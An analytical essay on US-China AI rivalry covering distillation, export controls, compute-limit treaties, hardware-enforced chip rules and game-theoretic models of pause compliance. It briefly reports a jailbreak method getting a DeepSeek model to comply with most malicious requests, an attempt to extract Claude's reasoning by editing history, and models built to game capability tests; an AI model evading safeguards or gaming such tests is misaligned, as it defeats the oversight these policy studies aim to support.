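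Chinese companies and officials give a different account of their success. In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited the model's improved design instead. In a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry attributes Chinese AI companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment.

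The best evidence that distillation matters is that American safeguards against it seem to have delayed a Chinese model. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its flagship GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to one person familiar with the matter. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. But a delay of a few months to one model is far from proof that distillation explains most of China's progress. The coming year may not settle the matter either, because Washington restricted the renting of compute just as the safeguards were beginning to work, and either could cause a slowdown.

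The safeguards also work only if every leading developer adopts them, because a company shut out by one developer can distill another's models. Moonshot reportedly did this after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

### China's own chips

Critics argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that will eventually make them ineffective. So far, that industry has not grown fast enough to do so. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will fall further behind in 2027, to 2 per cent of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia is growing faster.

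Controls on manufacturing equipment are a large part of the reason. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot yet make advanced memory in large quantities. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. They can train on Chinese chips, but it costs more.

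The controls are only one cause of China's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main semiconductor programmes years before 2022. But a developer that fears losing Nvidia's chips has a much stronger reason to put up with bad software for Chinese chips, and its complaints help to improve that software. China's decision to restrict the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale also suggests that Beijing will accept a shortage now to depend less on the United States later. The controls probably give the United States several years of advantage but leave it with less influence over Chinese AI afterwards.

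### The argument for a wider lead

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped most chip smuggling, overseas compute rental and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, which Anthropic considers the unstable one, the United States has left these routes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese businesses and ministries adopt the models quickly, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across much of the developing world.

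One of Anthropic's reasons is safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers take enough care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A longer lead over China would give American companies time to be careful, but they might not use it that way, because several of them would still be racing one another.

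Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make China more willing to cooperate on AI safety and trade. This may be true of small concessions, but the commitment problem makes large ones less likely, because China can rely less on American promises the further it falls behind.

The military argument is more persuasive. Anthropic writes that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws it found. A longer American lead would give defenders more time to repair such flaws.

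The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a critic of the controls, argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian, and that no military contractor would put sensitive work on a foreign cloud. The second point is sound, but a company can still train a civilian model in Malaysia and release it, and the Chinese armed forces can then run it on their own computers.

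A lead of 12 to 24 months, unlike today's, could be long enough for the leader to put a new weapon into service before the rival had a model good enough to design it. Anthropic presents an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression. It might deter a conventional attack, but a Chinese planner would see it as the kind of shift in power that makes a preventive attack worth considering.

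### The argument that controls are destabilising

The Cairo Review essay also warns that a country might launch a preventive attack, perhaps on data centres, if its officials believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the other. The controls reinforce that belief, because a government that works so hard to deny chips to a rival appears to think that reaching AGI first will be decisive.

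Restricting compute is most dangerous where Taiwan is concerned. The essay warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made there, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. The controls reduce what China would lose if the Taiwanese factories stopped working, because it can't legally buy their best products anyway. They also give China more to gain, because a war that stopped production would keep the American lead from growing. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China, up from roughly seven times now. These incentives are probably still weak compared with the cost of a war, and China remains more exposed than the United States to a collapse in chip supply. They would become stronger if the Chinese government thought the next few years would decide the AI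 competition.

China has also shown that it can retaliate without force. By May 2025, it had banned exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, which makers of electric vehicles and many other products need. After the rule on renting, the Commerce Ministry threatened further countermeasures "to firmly safeguard its national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

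Restricting another state's compute may do the most lasting damage to the idea of limiting compute at all. According to the Cairo Review essay, researchers first proposed controlling chips to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and American officials then narrowed the idea to controlling China. Chinese officials describe the result as containment. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions “typical economic coercion”*, 2026). Governments say such things partly for effect. But American officials who propose a joint limit now have to overcome the suspicion that it is the same policy under another name, which is reasonable after four years of rules written in Washington.

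### Trading controls for an agreement

The United States could offer to relax its controls in return for a limit that both sides accept and can check. The two countries have done some of the diplomacy this would require. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on renting took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

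Trading away the controls would be difficult because the United States gains about as much from them as China loses. The better they work, the more China would offer to have them lifted, but the less willing Washington would be to lift them. A bargain needs something that the two governments value differently. For example, the United States might care most about knowing what China does with its chips, and China might care most about a supply that no American president can suddenly cut off.

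Export controls have led to chip smuggling in China, which makes a verified limit on total compute harder to agree. Such a limit has to start from a count of what each side already has, and estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about as much as all the compute China has bought legally or made itself. Chinese owners of smuggled chips have strong reasons to hide them, and Beijing may not know where they all are.

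American promises are also hard to trust after repeated reversals. Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip to China, restricted them and allowed them again within about a year. Delivering chips in instalments would help. A country has to keep adding chips to keep its share of the world's compute, so the United States could punish a violation by holding back the next shipment. China could respond to an American violation by suspending inspections. The arrangement would work only until Chinese factories could replace the withheld chips, which gives the United States a reason to bargain within the next few years.

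Renting out compute would suit such a bargain better than selling chips. The owner of a data centre can see how much computing power a customer uses and can switch it off, but nobody can take back a chip that has reached China. ChinaTalk argues that Washington needs customer checks of this kind just to learn how China uses American compute. The United States has done nearly the reverse in 2026, opening the way for H200 sales to China in January and restricting rented compute in November. The November rule allows officials to grant licences case by case, so they could offer Chinese companies rented compute in exchange for information about how they use it. Beijing would dislike depending on a service that Washington could cut off, and would probably accept it only as a supplement to its own chips.

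## Which agreed limits would preserve the balance, and which would shift it?

If one state is ahead of another, an equal limit on compute would rarely make them equal. If both capped the size of their training runs, the follower could match the leader's best new model, but the leader could still run many more copies of its model. An equal ceiling on all compute could force the leader to give up most of its chips, while a freeze would keep the follower behind. Better algorithms would disrupt each of these arrangements in a different way.

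### Seven balance-of-power guarantees

A balance-of-power guarantee is an assurance that AI development will not significantly change the relative strength of the major states. It is a stronger commitment than a sovereignty guarantee, in which a leader promises only that its AI will not threaten others' survival. In *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe seven ways to provide one. Several of these rely on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a secure processor that Petrie and colleagues propose attaching to AI chips.

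| Guarantee | What it equalises | What it leaves unequal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training inputs | Scale of the largest new models | Number of copies, research, algorithms | FlexHEGs |
| Cap on total deployed compute | Computing capacity, if both have the same ceiling | Algorithms | Chip tracking |
| Cap on measured capability | Ability of the best models | Number of copies, cost of running them | Tests that developers can't cheat |
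| Shared access to leading models | Use of the best models | Chips to run them, skill to build the next one | Chips that run a model without revealing it |
| Mutual veto | Power to stop the other side | Everything else, until a state uses its veto | Chips that need a licence to work |
| Joint project | Development of the best models | Chips for using the results | Checks for secret projects |
| Limit on military build-up | Nothing, but it keeps forces near their present size | AI, economic strength, hacking | Ordinary arms inspection |

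Caps on training inputs, such as the number of operations or the amount of data, are among the easier limits for states to guarantee. However, a state with more compute could use its spare chips to run AI systems that search for better algorithms, which would in turn improve those systems. A cap on total compute would weaken this feedback loop, and governments could verify the cap by tracking chips from the factory to the data centre.

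The leader would share its model through what Aarne and Petrie call controlled deployment, putting it on secure chips held by the follower. The follower could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. The leader might charge a market price. Sharing the model would close the gap of three to eight months between American and Chinese models, but not the much larger gap in chips, so it would probably be worth more to a country with data centres and no leading developer than to China.

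A joint project would end the race to build the best model, though its members would have to agree on who ran it. Aarne and Petrie call such a project a significant political ask, but think it could grow out of sharing or mutual vetoes.

Inspectors can check limits on military build-up without any special chips, for example by counting drones. A ban on huge new drone fleets would slow a state's efforts to turn an AI lead into military power, but it would not cover hacking, persuasion or better strategy, which need no new equipment.

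### An 8-to-1 example

Suppose again that state A has 8 units of chips and state B has 1, and that each unit of chips does one unit of computation a month. The two states are considering three limits.

An equal cap on each training run might allow 3 units of computation. With all their chips, B could complete such a run in three months and A in eleven days. Their best new models would be about equally good, but in those three months A could train eight of them, or train one and use most of its chips for research and AI agents. If the cap were 24 units, a run at the cap would take A three months and B two years, so B's model would be out of date before it was finished.

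The effect of an equal ceiling on total compute also depends on its level. With a ceiling of 1 unit, A would have to switch off seven-eighths of its chips. With a ceiling of 8 units, A would lose nothing at first but could not expand, while B could catch up if it could obtain the chips. If B's stock doubled every nine months, catching up would take a little over two years.

A freeze would keep the ratio at 8 to 1. A would give up further growth, and B would give up hope of closing the gap with more hardware.

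Now suppose B finds a method that gets twice as much from each operation, and keeps it secret. In the table, B's computation counts double after the discovery. The table also includes a cap on measured capability, under which both states must stop at the same test score.

| Limit | Largest run, A to B | All AI work, A to B | Largest run after B's discovery | All AI work after B's discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
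| Equal cap on each run | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 unit | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Freeze | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Equal cap on capability | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Under a freeze, B's discovery only narrows A's lead, and B would need three such discoveries to catch up. Under a cap on the size of each training run, one discovery gives B the better model, and A can't respond with a larger run, though it could still do four times as much AI work. With equal ceilings, B would have the better model and could also do more AI work than A.

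A could also make the discovery. Under a cap on each run, it would have a better chance of doing so because it would have eight times as much compute for research. If it did, its best model would be twice as good by this measure, and its lead in total AI work would grow to 16 to 1.

If the other state copied the method, all the ratios would return to where they started, although both states would have more capable AI than the negotiators had planned for. The spread of new methods therefore protects the balance under a compute cap. But the cap also gives each state a stronger reason to keep its algorithms secret, because it can no longer gain an advantage by adding chips. The rivals would then compete over algorithms, which are the hardest part of AI to observe.

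### What naval and nuclear limits left out

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. For cruisers, it limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and not the number. Several navies soon built cruisers of that size. A cap on the computing power used in each training run would work like the cruiser rule, since every state could train models up to the same limit but a richer state could train more of them.

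The battleship ratio, which resembles a freeze, did not last. By 1934 Japan was demanding equality, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. China might likewise accept a smaller share of compute for a few years, but probably not once its own factories could make more chips. It would also want something in return, as Japan did. An American promise not to use its extra chips for military work would be much harder to check than the earlier promise not to fortify Pacific islands.

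The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what equality meant. Their interim agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept fewer launchers because it had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile, and the agreement limited neither. Senator Henry Jackson then persuaded Congress to insist on equal numbers in any later treaty. Soviet negotiators wanted "equal security" instead. They argued that equal numbers would leave the Soviet Union weaker, because American aircraft based in Europe, British and French missiles, and China all threatened it.

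In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, which left out British and French missiles and American aircraft based in Europe. Both sides still added thousands of warheads over the next decade, because one missile could carry several.

China could argue, as the Soviet Union did about nuclear weapons, that a ceiling on chips inside each country would leave out American-owned data centres in the Gulf and the chips of American allies. The United States could reply that China has more electricity and closer ties between its companies and its armed forces. The negotiators would also have to decide what to count. A limit on the number of chips would encourage both states to build more powerful ones, as the limit on missile launchers encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to add warheads. Measuring total computing power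 in H100-equivalents would solve that problem, but both states could still do more with the same computing power by improving their algorithms.

### A ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its main purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe, rather than to preserve the balance of power. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not be restricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre.

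A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could reach the upper threshold in a month, so having more chips than that would not help either superpower train a bigger model. The ban would also cover models much less advanced than the leading ones. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount of computation, and GPT-4 about twenty times. A group of 16 H100s, the largest allowed without monitoring, would need about five years to reach the upper threshold.

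The plan proposed by Scher and colleagues would probably protect the American technological lead at first, although they list the loss of that lead among its drawbacks. Companies could go on running existing models, and Chinese developers could not legally train new ones large enough to catch up by the usual route. The United States would also keep about seven times as much compute as China for running its models. It would mainly give up the chance to extend its lead. China would gain an equal seat on the council that governed the agreement, but its negotiators could reasonably see the rest as freezing China in second place.

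The coalition would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, keeping models at the same level would mean lowering the threshold from 10²⁴ to about 10²² operations within four years. Otherwise, after three years, 16 unmonitored H100s could produce in ten weeks a model that would take them five years today.

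Progress could be much faster than that. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After one year of progress at the highest rate, the same 16 chips would need only a month. One proposal described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would have member states review a threshold at least once a year. Yearly reviews might be enough if progress were threefold a year, but not if it were near sixtyfold.

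Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which reduce the computation AI needs. One invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, as much as two years of ordinary progress would. They think a research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This argument becomes much less convincing as AI takes over the research, because AI systems could continue the work in secret after the human researchers had stopped.

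A lower threshold would also leave more states with enough chips to break it. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China halted, another country's developers would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that watching known chips and tracking new ones would still be feasible at low thresholds, but detecting hidden chips would not.

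Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to impose such limits, and sorts the possible causes by how hard they would be to reverse. A state that refuses inspections could be persuaded to change its mind. Recovering chips that had spread to hidden sites would be difficult, and undoing the discovery of a better algorithm or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. Even an unreleased model would be a lasting problem, because no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but just a few can run it. Once a dangerous model existed, a limit on training would be too late, and governments would have to monitor very small clusters too.

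These arguments support acting early, but the steps Barnett recommends would favour the United States and its allies over China. Governments would keep advanced chip-making among a few producers, restrict exports of the machines it requires, and offer small buyers remote access to chips instead of the chips themselves. These steps would make a later agreement easier to enforce, but they would also keep China dependent on American and allied suppliers, much as the present export controls do. The Chinese government would therefore have good reason to doubt that they were only a precaution.

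### Limiting capability instead

A limit on what AI models can do would not need constant revision as algorithms improved. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

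The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how well a model that has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2 and its log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of that number, would be about 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's expectation that new "transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

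Perplexity improves with better pretraining algorithms as well as with more chips, so a limit based on it would cover some of the progress that a cap on compute misses. But it would miss progress from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also published the company's own scores on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic worries that laboratories would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and use the delay to find better training methods.

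OpenAI's models support the objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress up to GPT-5.2.

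Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses 19 open-weight models to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. At the same perplexity, models improved by 6.9 points a year on the capability index, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3. A perplexity cap would therefore cut the pace by about half at most, if the result also holds for private models. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and laboratories would put more effort into the later stage of training if a cap limited the first.

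Progress in pretraining has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. If negotiators proposed a limit on log-perplexity 0.01 below that of the best current model, they would now have about three weeks before a new model reached it, compared with more than five months at the old rate.

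Comparing developers is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' scores per token and makes them look closer to any limit. Ivanov corrected for such differences, so an agreement could do the same. Cheating would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a very capable model could be built never to use the letter Z, which would make its score much worse. They consider a perplexity limit useful but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

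Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. The proposal is addressed to companies, and its effect on the balance between states would depend on whether Chinese companies joined. If only American companies stopped at a limit, a wait of three to eight months could be enough for Chinese developers to catch up. If everyone stopped, those behind would still catch up, and whoever first proved that its safeguards worked could move ahead. That would reward safety research but also give each government a reason to reject its rival's proof.

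### Who would control the rules

Hardware can enforce many of these limits, but then a state's power depends partly on who can change the rules. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip and a guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes into or out of the chip. The processor signs its statements about the chip's work with a secret key. If someone opens the case, the device erases the key and may also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

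Rivals would be unlikely to trust a processor that only one of them had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. The rules would be software, and the simplest arrangement would require every approver to sign each new version. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and smaller states might share a seat. Each approver would have a veto, which would make abuse difficult, but the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be.

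Voting would make rules easier to change. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to block it. The other members could outvote a state with fewer and slow down a type of chip used mainly in that country, or put pressure on the leading state to share its technology. The United States and China would both insist on enough votes to block changes, so for them voting would differ little from a veto.

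Expiry dates would give the states that approve the rules a way to threaten a shutdown. Each version of the rules might last three months, so that every chip had to adopt the latest one. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, all the chips would stop. In the 8-to-1 example, a shutdown would idle 8 units in A and only 1 in B, so B would lose less by carrying out the threat. B would lose even less if it had older, smuggled or home-made chips outside the system. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the controls could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign new rules.

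The approvers could prevent a shutdown by letting a single approver extend the current rules. But after agreeing to stricter rules, that state might secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority would make this harder, but if there were only three approvers, two could use their majority to force concessions from the third.

Another solution is fallback rules that take effect when the others expire. They would always allow small computations, and perhaps models that the approvers had already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare them to a bill of rights. Fallback rules would make a deadlock less damaging, but who gained from one would depend on what the rules allowed. If they allowed states to run existing models but not to train new ones, a deadlock would work like a freeze and favour the leading state. Major states would probably not accept an indefinite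 ban on advanced research, and early versions of the hardware may not support fallback rules.

A verified limit would not let any government switch off another's chips. A state worried about losing control of its own data centres would probably accept such a limit more readily than one with a remote off switch, even though its rival could cheat more easily.

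## When would both states gain more by complying than by cheating?

A state gains more by complying with a limit on AI when it thinks a race would be dangerous and when being the first to start one would not help it much. Recent models suggest that both conditions could hold when an agreement begins. They give less reason to expect the agreement to last, because states that kept adding chips could cheat faster every year.

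### The odds that make cheating worthwhile

Aarne and Petrie model two rival states that have agreed to restrain their AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, because it preserves the balance of power and avoids the main risks. Winning a race is worth U(W). P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or AI that nobody can control. P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it breaks the agreement first. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, so a state complies if:

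U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the state gains more by complying than by cheating as long as its chance of winning is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could plausibly detect a violation early enough to keep a cheating state's chance of winning below that level.

The 10 per cent risk is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the respondents allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate. The value of winning is more of a guess. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10, and one that cared only about keeping what it had would put it near 1. The choice matters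 because, at a 10 per cent risk, a state that valued winning above about 2.2 would rather race at even odds than keep the agreement.

| Value of winning | Value of losing | What is fixed | The state complies if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 10% risk of catastrophe | its chance of winning is below 0.74 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% risk of catastrophe | its chance of winning is below 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 10% risk of catastrophe | its chance of winning is below 0.61 |
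| 1.5 | 0 | 80% chance of winning | the risk is above 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 80% chance of winning | the risk is above 23% |

The third and fifth rows relax the assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5, a state that loses the race still gets something, so the chance of winning it needs to gain more by cheating than by complying falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

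Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable at any odds of winning if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but this does not follow from their inequality. For a state that is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, the inequality requires P(doom) to be above 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 4, the paper's threshold is a 25 per cent risk, while the correct threshold is 75 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe would value cheating at about 2.5, compared with 1 for complying.

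The same calculation applies to joining an agreement, and the leader is the harder state to persuade. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it joins only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower. The follower could therefore concede a lot to raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08 and still do better than by racing. For example, it could accept a limit that left the leader with more chips.

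### Verified and enforced limits

A cheating state's chance of winning depends partly on how states uphold the limit. Under a verified limit, a state that cheats can start forbidden work at once, but its rival can do the same as soon as it notices the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the cheating state's odds to stay close to even.

An enforced limit is harder to break, but a successful violation could bring a larger advantage. If a state secretly found a flaw that let it remove the built-in restrictions from large numbers of its chips, its rival might need a long time to do the same. If winning is worth 1.5 and there is a 10 per cent risk, cheating is worth 0.74 with a 55 per cent chance of winning, but 1.08 with an 80 per cent chance. Even so, Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verified limit would usually be more stable.

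Their comparison assumes that a state has already found a way around the hardware. An enforced limit is meant to make that rare, and the inequality leaves out how rare it is. Enforcement would also be better if a very brief violation could be decisive, since inspectors could not help a victim that had only hours to respond. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could gain a decisive advantage so quickly.

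A verified agreement could also collapse more suddenly, because both states would have plenty of unrestricted chips that they could switch to forbidden work. Fear of such a collapse may discourage cheating, but the speed of the collapse would make any failure more dangerous. After a small violation, the state that cheated could try to rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections, though a rival that had found one secret data centre would have good reason to suspect there were others.

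### How long a follower needs to catch up

In the inequality, the advantage of cheating first is a fixed number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how that advantage changes during a pause in which a leader and a follower both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. If the follower then secretly resumes work on capabilities, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower overtakes it.

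The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If δ is that share and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research, a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed catches a halted leader in:

months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

For example, suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower gains 13 points in the first month through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed it would catch up in about six months. But diffusion slows as the gap narrows, adding only about 6.6 points a month once the gap is down to 50 and almost nothing near the end, so catching up takes about twelve months. In the full model, where the follower's own research speeds up, diffusion provides 81 per cent of its progress at first.

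Adding chips during a pause shortens the time a follower would need to catch up if it broke out. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that broke out at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. After one year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. An observer comparing the two states' best models would see no change in the gap over those two years.

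### The price of deterrence

To find when a state gains more by cheating, Gan assigns each state a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling the strategic outcome. The states split the 4 equally unless one breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each state. Breaking out successfully while the rival pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, to the state that does it.

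| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. Monitoring changes this because a state that discovers a breakout in time can resume its own programme. It has a reason to do so, since racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the probability of timely detection, cheating does not pay when:

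1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32 per cent. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one in a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, so a shorter window requires more frequent findings.

Each state gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m, where m is the monthly rate of findings. Each state will therefore accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

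| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing after monitoring costs | Better than a race, worth 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the states no longer gain from cooperating voluntarily. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the states would rather race than pay for that deterrence. Even before month 18.9, the states could fail to cooperate, because each would still race if it expected the other to.

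This deterrence is also weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 per cent of breakouts would succeed. Cutting that share to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each state about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. With minimum monitoring, a government that calculated as the model assumes would still comply, but its rival might not feel safe relying on that.

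### What would make an agreement last longer

The date of month 18.9 moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | Never |
| States are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
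| Leader expects 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower that depends on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits more from new chips. If, at the start of the pause, it had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, two such states could at least begin an agreement.

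When the stakes are unequal and the leader expects to win most of the control in a race, the follower expects less from an agreement that preserves their relative positions, so it is more tempted to break out. A wide lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it can also make the follower less willing to comply. Gan varies these two effects separately and does not estimate which is stronger.

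Matching safety research would make the pause itself safer. In a simulated 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third when the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying that cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoff table raises the value of cooperation to 2.6 and shortens the window cooperation needs to 5.44 months. The benefit would remain even if the cost of monitoring rose by up to 27 per cent. This looks like one of the more promising terms for negotiators, because it benefits both states without requiring a concession from either.

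In Gan's model, a leader gains more from protecting its algorithms than from restricting its rival's hardware. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving the diffusion of the leader's algorithms lengthens it to 14.9. Gan does not consider the feasibility or downsides of either approach, including the distrust that export controls cause.

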